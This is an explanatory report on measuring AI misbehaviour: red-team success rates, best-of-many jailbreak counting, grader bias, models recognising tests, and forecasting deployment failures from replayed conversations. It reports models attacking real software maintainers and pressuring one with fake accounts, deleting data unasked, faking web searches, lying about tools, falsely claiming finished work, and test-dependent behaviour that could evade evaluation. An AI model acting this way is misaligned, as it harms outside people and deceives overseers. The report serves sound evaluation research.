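In red teaming, people or programs attack an AI system to find out how it fails. A red-team trial usually measures the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals that the attacks achieve. Evaluators choose the goals and prompts, the attacker (a person, a script or another AI model), the model version and its settings, the safeguards around it, and the grader. To compare two conditions, they change one of these and keep the rest fixed.

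Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran a trial of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They put eight models through the same 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, with the usual filters against cyber misuse switched off. Each challenge had a target the model was allowed to attack, and the team counted how often the model attacked outsiders instead, such as people who maintain free software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

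A model's replies vary by chance, so the team ran each scenario two to five times per model. Repetition averages out this variation but adds no new scenarios. If the 500 runs of Mythos 5 were independent, the 60% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If each scenario always ended the same way, the repetitions would add no information and the standard error would be about 5 points. The true standard error is probably between the two.

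Even a setting that is the same for every model can affect some more than others. Opus 4.8 produced such long reasoning that it reached its length limit in 153 of 200 runs, so its measured rate of 8% may be too low.

Random assignment matters most when the attackers are human. Someone who has broken into one version of a system has learned tricks to try on the next, so evaluators can't reuse a person on both versions as they can a prompt. Instead, they can randomly assign each attacker to the protected or unprotected version, as in a medical trial.

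### The same prompts with and without a safeguard

Running the same prompts with and without a safeguard isolates the safeguard's causal effect on those prompts, and estimates it more precisely than comparing two separate sets of prompts would.

Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard, and a filter lowers the success rate from 90% to 80% on easy prompts and from 20% to 10% on hard ones. If evaluators run the same 200 prompts with and without the filter, the estimated effect of 10 points has a standard error of 3.5 points. If they draw a separate random set of 200 for each condition, the standard error is 5.0 points, because one set may happen to contain more easy prompts. With separate sets, they would need about 400 prompts per condition to bring the standard error down to 3.5 points.

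The result may still not apply to real attackers. If the evaluators wrote their prompts to beat the unprotected system, the filter will probably look more effective than it would be against people who know about it and adapt.

Comparisons between model versions have a similar problem. The Challenging Prompts test in the study by Williams and colleagues consists of real prompts on which models had previously misbehaved. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 1% of all prompts, but on different ones. The old model would fail every prompt in a test made from its own failures and the new one would fail none, although both misbehave equally often in use.

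### How evaluators count attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an established one. The study used one reply to each harmful request for the established method but 392 for the new one, from which a scoring model picked the reply most likely to count as harmful. If an attack works with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

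| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 92% | almost 100% |

To measure the effect of repetition alone, researchers sent 160 plain requests to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks also counted the best of about 50 attempts. The most successful jailbreak reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different graders, but the jailbreaks may have added little to the effect of repeating a request.

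The average success rate for a single attempt doesn't determine the success rate over repeated attempts. If 20% of requests always work and the others never do, the success rate is 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If every request works 20% of the time, the single-attempt rate is still 20%, but the chance that at least one of 49 attempts works is nearly 100%. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% under most settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made replies more random.

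Counting the best of many attempts is useful for studying a determined attacker who can retry freely, and counting single attempts for studying how the system answers one request. Comparing a rate of one kind with a rate of the other is a mistake.

### Prompts and graders

The earlier comparison of jailbreaks also reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were most vulnerable to requests about political activities, with a success rate above 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in this category and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, with seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The high rate is therefore weak evidence about the models' safety.

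Even suitable prompts can give a failure rate far from the one in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the Challenging Prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In production, meaning real use after release, sexual content had the higher rate, with 110.2 failures per 100,000 responses compared with 13.7 for violence. The test rate was about 1,200 times the production rate for violence and 60 times for sexual content, so no single factor could convert test rates into production rates. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the test prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but its production failure rate in that category was 11.4 per 100,000.

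Grader mistakes add another bias. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = α × (share of successes the grader catches) + (1 − α) × (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The grader is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the grader catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first system, but catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the second. Checking the grader's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference in its errors.

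Evaluators can correct for it by having people label a sample of answers from each system, then using those labels to estimate the two error rates and solving the formula for α. They need to do this separately for each condition even when they test only one model, because a safeguard that changes the style of the answers could also change how often the grader is wrong.

### How often models recognise a test

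A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each transcript as a test or ordinary use. Automated monitors searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for metagaming (reasoning about how the task is scored or supervised).

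| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
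| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

Scheming tests check whether a model deceives or sabotages, and reward-hacking tests check whether it gets a good score without properly doing the task. The detector relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms in production involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

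The first column measures what a model can recognise when asked, which is different from what it reasons about during a task. The detector identified nearly all the AIME transcripts as tests, but only 1.46% of them contained metagaming.

Metagaming rates also varied widely across the 15 scheming tests. About 6,000 of the 10,000 samples came from one test, in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation, and 96% of that test's samples contained metagaming. Three tests had no metagaming, and the median rate was about 5%. The pooled figure of 62% therefore depends heavily on how many samples each test contributed.

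### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's recognition that it is being tested biases the measured rate only if it changes what the model does. Williams and colleagues had monitors rate how much metagaming influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in production. These ratings are interpretations of the model's written reasoning, so an experiment would be better evidence.

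OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, describes work related to a collaboration with the safety lab Apollo Research. They followed the model o3 through training that rewarded it for solving difficult tasks, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one test, where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, it reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change.

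Between the end of that training and o3's release, metagaming fell from 55% to 3% in a test about falsifying logs, and misbehaviour fell from 95% to 0.7%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 24% to 55% and misbehaviour rose from 2% to 11%. We therefore can't tell from a high rate of metagaming whether a test overstates or understates misbehaviour. A low rate isn't conclusive either, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not rule out that the model had merely stopped writing such reasoning down.

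The underperformance test had two versions, both of which told the model it was being evaluated. In the first, a score above a threshold would block the model's release, and in the second, a score below it would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training only in the first version. The incentive in the task therefore affects how much a model reasons about a test, even when the test is equally easy to recognise.

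Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour. In one experiment, *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of whether models' own values bias their answers, added a note to every prompt stating that it was part of an evaluation. The models mentioned evaluation more often, and the measured bias fell greatly. The note might also have worked as a warning to be careful, so the effect could be smaller when a model notices a test without being told.

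### AISI's replay of a real attack

AISI had a chance to test the opposite message, that a target was real. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. It had described the maintainer as a "persona", as though the maintainer were part of the exercise.

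Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this case with simulated internet responses. They stopped just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then edited the summary of earlier work that it would continue from. The edits stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to 16.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But its attack rate did not fall, and it still attacked in all 25 samples with 16 edits, so a model's answers to questions can be a poor guide to its behaviour. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples. The 95% intervals for the two rates are roughly 86% to 100% and 3% to 31%, so the instruction clearly had a large effect in this situation.

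Two kinds of awareness could bias such tests in opposite directions. A model that takes the whole environment to be simulated may attack more readily than it would in reality, which would make the test overstate the risk. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs of the 100 scenarios, so its 32% is hard to interpret. The test would understate the risk if a model recognised it as an alignment test and behaved better than usual. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models mentioned it much more often and attacked much less, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become safer or only better at recognising the test.

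### Behaviour that depends on something rare in testing

Srivastava (2026) formalises this problem in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* for black-box tests, in which evaluators see only a model's outputs. Suppose the model behaves exactly like a safe one unless its input has some feature, called a trigger. The trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs and in at least a share δ of real ones. It can be something ordinary, such as snow for a self-driving car that engineers tested mostly in dry weather and sold to someone in a snowy region.

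Let L be the difference in the model's average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. If evaluators draw m test inputs at random, then in the worse of the two cases (a safe model or one with the trigger) the expected error of any estimate of the risk in deployment is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

The last factor is the chance that none of the m tests contains the trigger. If none does, the two models produce the same results, and no analysis can distinguish them. If ε is 0.001, evaluators need 1,000 tests on average to encounter the trigger once, and 2,996 for a 95% chance of encountering it.

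The GPT-5.2 measurements show how extreme ε and δ could be. The detector classified about 0.01% of the scheming test transcripts and about 95% of production conversations as real. If a model misbehaved exactly when it judged a conversation to be real, 1,000 scheming tests would have a 90% chance of missing the behaviour. With L = 1, the formula gives an expected error of at least 21 percentage points. There is no evidence that GPT-5.2 behaves like this.

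The theorem assumes that evaluators have no data from deployment and that the model gives no sign of the trigger on other inputs. It also concerns the worst possible model, and Srivastava notes that it does not imply that typical models have such triggers. It still affects how to interpret a test that finds no problems. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage when they tested four leading models as coding assistants on safety research. This result is evidence about situations like those tested, but it can't put an upper bound on the rate of sabotage in situations the tests left out.

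Another of Srivastava's theorems covers evaluators who choose each prompt in response to earlier answers. Its lower bound on the error is (εL/4) × (1 − mε), which is at most L/(16m). After 1,000 prompts, that is less than 0.01 percentage points, so the theorem doesn't show that such evaluators could miss a large risk. To show that, Srivastava uses cryptography and describes a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a valid secret code. The deployment environment can generate these codes, but evaluators can't feasibly find one. Someone would probably have to build such a system on purpose.

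Srivastava also proposes using a probe inside the model to detect the trigger, and calculates how many samples this would take. The calculation corrects for the probe's mistakes, but the correction fails when triggers are rare. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, the trigger appears in 1% of real inputs, and the model misbehaves on exactly those inputs. The corrected estimate of its misbehaviour rate on trigger inputs would be about 9%, when the true rate is 100%.

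### Severe and rare situations

Controlled tests are most useful for situations that ordinary use rarely produces. Williams and colleagues point out that a sample of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing at least one is about 10%. Evaluators who can construct the situation can repeat it as often as they like.

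Controlled safety tests can also show that a failure is possible without using a representative sample. Ten runs out of 122 were enough to reveal that models would attack real people during a test, and AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt red teaming from their criticism when its purpose is to find examples of failure rather than measure a rate.

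Controlled tests can measure how well a safeguard works in rare situations. Suppose an instruction lowers a model's attack rate from 60% to 10% in a situation that arises once in a million conversations. Evaluators could detect the difference with about 50 test runs, half with the instruction and half without. They would need about 50 million ordinary conversations to observe the same number of cases.

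## What deployment logs and replayed conversations show

Users choose the prompts in a deployment log, so the log avoids the main weakness of controlled safety tests as a measure of misbehaviour rates. It contains the users' messages and the model's replies, and often the model's written reasoning and its use of tools such as web search. But logs have their own biases, and before a release they contain nothing from the new model. Deployment simulation addresses the second problem by giving the new model the openings of old conversations and grading its replies.

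### What distorts a log

The logs available to analysts leave out many conversations. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded business and programming traffic, OpenAI's employees, and Temporary Chats, a setting that people may well choose for sensitive requests. Suppose the excluded conversations are 5% of the total and have a misbehaviour rate of 100 per 100,000, compared with 10 per 100,000 for the rest. The overall rate would then be 14.5 per 100,000, and the rate in the log would be about 30% too low.

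Traffic also changes while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, though the opposite was true of the categories that varied most. OpenAI also updated its models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. An analyst who simply compares the logs of two models will mix up changes in the model with changes in its users and instructions.

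Filters create another difference between what a model writes and what people see. The forecasts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) are for the model's own output, and OpenAI expects lower rates in production, where other safeguards also operate. Filters can also cause confounding. OpenAI restricts sexual and gory content more tightly for users it believes are under 18. If an analyst compared accounts with and without these restrictions, age would confound the comparison, much as health did in the wellness programme, because it would influence both who was restricted and what they asked for.

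Grader mistakes matter more for logs than for difficult tests because misbehaviour is rare in ordinary use. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses and the grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, the false alarms double the measured rate. OpenAI suspected a problem of this kind with GPT-5.5, because removing personal details from conversations may have made some replies look like fabricated facts.

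Using the same grader before and after release makes the two measurements comparable but not necessarily correct. A forecast of 20 flags per 100,000 can match the observed rate exactly even if half the flags are false alarms.

### How deployment simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
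2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour with an automated audit.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each category of misbehaviour, and count how many replies it flags. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Evaluators can run two models on the same conversation openings, so changes in the users don't affect the comparison. The openings also give a model few signs that it is being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests.

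The new model writes only one reply in each replay, and the old model wrote the earlier replies in the opening. If the new model would have led the conversation in a different direction, the replay misses what would have followed. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

### The forecasts and the baselines

The study covers four releases of OpenAI's "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The logs contain about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the others. Graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine include lying about tools, concealing uncertainty and falsely claiming to have finished work.

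Williams and colleagues made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts after the real rates were available. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are a stricter test. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main analysis uses this second set.

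The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler baselines. The previous-rate baseline assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one did in production. The other baseline uses the deliberately difficult Challenging Prompts tests. For each category, they plotted the test failure rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 against their production rates, both on a log scale, and fitted a line. They then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's production rate from its test failure rate.

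A forecast based on a line through only three points can easily be wrong. For non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 had a perfect test score, the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, much closer to the actual 11.4.

### Predicting the direction of change

The easier task is to predict whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Nine categories have Challenging Prompts tests, so the three model changes give 27 cases. In 13 of them, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the tests did so in 7 (54%).

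One category accounts for part of the gap. Three of the tests' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any test prompt, so the tests couldn't predict a change. In the other 10 cases, the simulation was right in 9 and the tests in 7. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, the release with blind forecasts. The simulation got all four right and the tests got two.

In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the tests 9 times, both close to chance. Small changes are hard to predict and also matter less for release decisions.

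### Predicting the rate itself

The simulation did less well against the previous-rate baseline. The next table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Simulated GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
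| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the announcement of the study, reports a median error of 1.5×, meaning the typical forecast was too high or too low by that factor. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline, with a median error of about 1.5× for both.

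The registered comparison scored each forecast by the probability it had assigned to the number of incidents that later occurred. The simulation scored better than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two thirds of the time.

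The simulation may still add something, because common misbehaviours dominate the score and three categories largely decided the result. The simulation gained a lot on lying about tools, which it correctly predicted would triple, but lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking combined. Without fabricated facts, it would have had the better overall score.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5×, and in only 3 of the other 9. One would expect this, because assuming no change works well when little changes. But before a release, evaluators don't know which categories will change and can only see where the simulated rate differs from the previous one. In the published figures, the two differed by at least 1.5× in 8 categories, and the simulation was closer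 to the actual rate in 4 of them. A large predicted change was therefore a reason to investigate, but not a reliable forecast.

The simulation scored better than the Challenging Prompts baseline in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the researchers corrected two errors after they saw the outcomes. One was in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and the other was a copying mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. Before the corrections, the p-values were 0.006 against Challenging Prompts and 0.20 against the previous rate. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, so the researchers weren't adjusting the analysis in its favour, but they say the final result should not count as confirmatory.

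The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and 54% figures but not the comparison with the previous rate. A reader could easily think the simulation had beaten every simple alternative.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, is a misbehaviour in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation suggested that the problem would nearly disappear after GPT-5.2, but its actual rate tripled.

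A forecast can fail because people start different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own deployment, once these existed. The ratio of the forecast to the actual rate then splits exactly into two factors:

forecast / actual rate = (simulated rate on old openings / simulated rate on new openings) × (simulated rate on new openings / actual rate)

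Only the openings change in the first factor, so it measures the shift in conversations. The second compares simulation with reality for the same model and source of openings, so it measures the mismatch in the environment. The two can cancel. If the old openings halve the rate and the artificial environment doubles it, the forecast will be correct by luck.

The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×, so the environment alone must have made the calculator hacking forecast at least eight times too low.

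Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT users, which they have since fixed. That would explain why calculator hacking was affected most, since it depends on how the model uses a tool, and small differences in the tool or its instructions could easily change that. The shift in openings was probably small because the releases were only months apart and served much the same users. It could be much larger when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, since people will then ask for different things.

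Evaluators can measure the environment error before a release by simulating the old model and comparing the result with its log. The simulation of GPT-5.2 gave a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, while the production rate was 56.0, so it was already clear that the simulation ran low. The GPT-5.4 forecast was too low by a similar proportion. The shift in openings is harder to check because the new openings don't exist until people use the new model. The weekly variation suggests that evaluators should draw openings from the most recent conversations, which the study did not do.

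### Simulating tools for coding agents

The environment is hardest to reproduce when a model works as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and evaluators can't safely let an unreleased model repeat them on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

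The simulation worked much better when the model that played the tools could look up the original tool responses, a copy of the code from the time of the task, a database of past tool calls, and read-only versions of network services. To test realism, the researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of these sources and 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

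A simulation could look realistic enough to pass this test and still give inaccurate rates of misbehaviour, for example if it produced too few of the rare tool failures that lead to it. More direct evidence of accuracy comes from simulating GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, which gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also compares simulated with real use. In simulations of internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of Sol. The agreement is encouraging, but some simulations started from work with a near-final version of Sol, an advantage a true forecast would not have.

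### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't obtain OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. People got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publish their chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Predictions from WildChat openings had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for openings from recent production data. The WildChat predictions were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, which is better than chance but too unreliable for choosing between two similar models.

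*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives results for 19 categories and a larger set of models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3. About 95% of its WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate, and the correlation was 0.65. Old conversation openings can also reveal a new model's faults. With WildChat, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in production, even though the behaviour did not exist when people wrote the conversations.

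The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. They report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. The same post gives a mean error of 3.6× across eight misalignment categories that include all six, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. The two averages must come from different calculations, and a few very large errors may explain the 37. A separate statistical test also found significantly worse forecasts for the agentic categories, so it is more certain that those forecasts were worse than that they were worse by a factor of 37.

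WildChat is of little use for studying such behaviour. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Few involve the long tasks with files and tools that people now give to agents.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, although the graders for misalignment rely on it. Without the reasoning, the mean error on these categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1× for the three models in the paper, which was not a statistically significant difference, and from 3.6× to 4.0× for the five models in the blog post. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

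Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply to 10,000 prompts contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and their ranking on WildChat was almost identical to their ranking on Petri (rank correlation 0.97).

Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults, such as invented facts and poor handling of instructions, drive both rankings. If so, the similarity between the rankings doesn't show that ordinary chats reveal how a model will behave when the stakes are high. The judge may also favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too and could have the same bias.

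### Later results and objections

OpenAI has continued to use the method, but by July 2026 it had not repeated the GPT-5.4 test. The GPT-5.5 system card called the procedure "still experimental" and said some estimates were significantly biased. By the time GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes.

OpenAI reported smaller errors when it simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, with a median of 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misalignment. These figures measure only the mismatch in the environment and leave out the shift in openings, so they are not comparable with the 1.5× for complete forecasts. They do suggest that the largest source of error has shrunk, at least for disallowed content, where chance could explain most of the remaining differences. For misalignment, several differences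 were too large to be explained by chance.

A later release shows why evidence from real use is still needed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) describes a test in which simulated users tried to draw the model into unsafe conversations about self-harm. The share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol, but online experiments showed no increase in bad replies on the subject. Ordinary users may rarely have such conversations, or the experiments may have missed a small increase. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy.

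*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that nobody can draw qualitative conclusions about a model's alignment from quantitative tests of mundane use. This objection is sound when someone cites low rates of misbehaviour in ordinary conversations as evidence that a model would not deceive or sabotage in an unusual situation. It has less force against a forecast that a model will lie about its tools in 200 of every 100,000 responses, because that forecast is about ordinary use.

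The method may also become less reliable if models' written reasoning becomes less informative. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. If the grader relied on written reasoning, as it did for Sol, part of the fall could be misbehaviour that it missed. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, who worked on the simulation study, as "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability.

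### New and very rare misbehaviour

The automated audit is meant to find problems that don't have a category yet. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and the audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before release. This evidence covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the test.

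In the GPT-5.4 log, the audit found no new type of misalignment. Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that none occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 responses, assuming the audit detects any type with at least ten examples in the sample. An experiment with a different monitor, which OpenAI uses for internal coding work, gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI imitated unanticipated problems by removing the description of each known category in turn from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases at least a moderate rating, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious, and human reviewers mainly read cases rated serious.

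OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Even at exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no example. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri reduce the number of samples by extrapolating from a version of the same model with less safety training, in which the harmful behaviour is common, to the safer model. Their results are for a small model, Qwen 3 4B. A better estimate for the available prompts would still not cover situations that those prompts leave out.

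Replayed conversations can miss failures that come with a model's new abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and the company paused access while it built new tests and added closer monitoring. Replaying conversations with earlier models could reveal such failures only if those conversations already involved the same kind of long, independent work.

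## When safety tests and deployment logs can be pooled

Nobody seems to have published an application of cross-validated weighting to AI safety data, so the cases below are calculations with invented figures. The formula for the best λ, v/(v + w + b²), applies unchanged to misbehaviour rates. If the true rate is p, an estimate from n independent conversations has variance p(1 − p)/n.

Cross-validation targets whatever quantity the held-out folds represent, which is a problem when the folds consist of safety tests. These tests represent ordinary use only if evaluators drew them at random from ordinary use, and evaluators usually don't.

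### A red-team test and a log

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of 2,000 red-team prompts, while its log shows a rate of 0.01%. An analyst who treats the red-team test as the trial has a variance v of 0.2 × 0.8/2,000 = 0.00008. The log appears to have a bias of about 0.2, so b² is about 0.04, and

best λ = 0.00008 / (0.00008 + 0.04) ≈ 0.002

The combined estimate is still 20%, which is reasonable for red-team prompts like these but about 2,000 times too high for ordinary use. Cross-validation does not detect this error because every held-out fold also consists of red-team prompts.

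Yang and colleagues point out that an analyst can target a different population by changing which data cross-validation holds out. To target deployment, the analyst would hold out folds of real conversations instead. But if the log contains 200,000 conversations, the best weight for the red-team test is about one in a hundred million. Averaging the two sources is useless whichever population the analyst targets, because they measure different things.

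A sounder way to use both is to multiply the frequency of a risky situation in the log by the rate at which the model misbehaves when tested in that situation. Suppose 10 of a million logged conversations involve someone asking an agent to delete data it shouldn't, and the model complies in 20% of 200 test runs of that situation. The estimated rate is 10 × 0.2 = 2 per million conversations, with a typical error of about 35%. Measuring the rate directly with the same precision would take about 4 million conversations.

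This is the same idea as reweighting a trial to match the patients in a clinic. It assumes that the model behaves in the tests as it would in real situations of the same kind, which may be false if the model can distinguish the tests from real use. The method also covers only the situations the evaluators thought of.

### A random sample of real conversations

Pooling works much better when the small source is a random sample of real use. Suppose a developer draws 2,000 conversations at random from the log and has people grade them carefully, while an automatic grader labels another 200,000. The true misbehaviour rate is 1%. The automatic grader catches 90% of the misbehaviour but wrongly flags 0.3% of the other conversations, so its labels give a rate of about 1.2%, which is 0.2 percentage points too high.

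In squared percentage points, the variance of the human-graded sample is 0.0495, the variance of the log is 0.0006 and the squared bias is 0.04. So

best λ = 0.0495 / (0.0495 + 0.0006 + 0.04) ≈ 0.55

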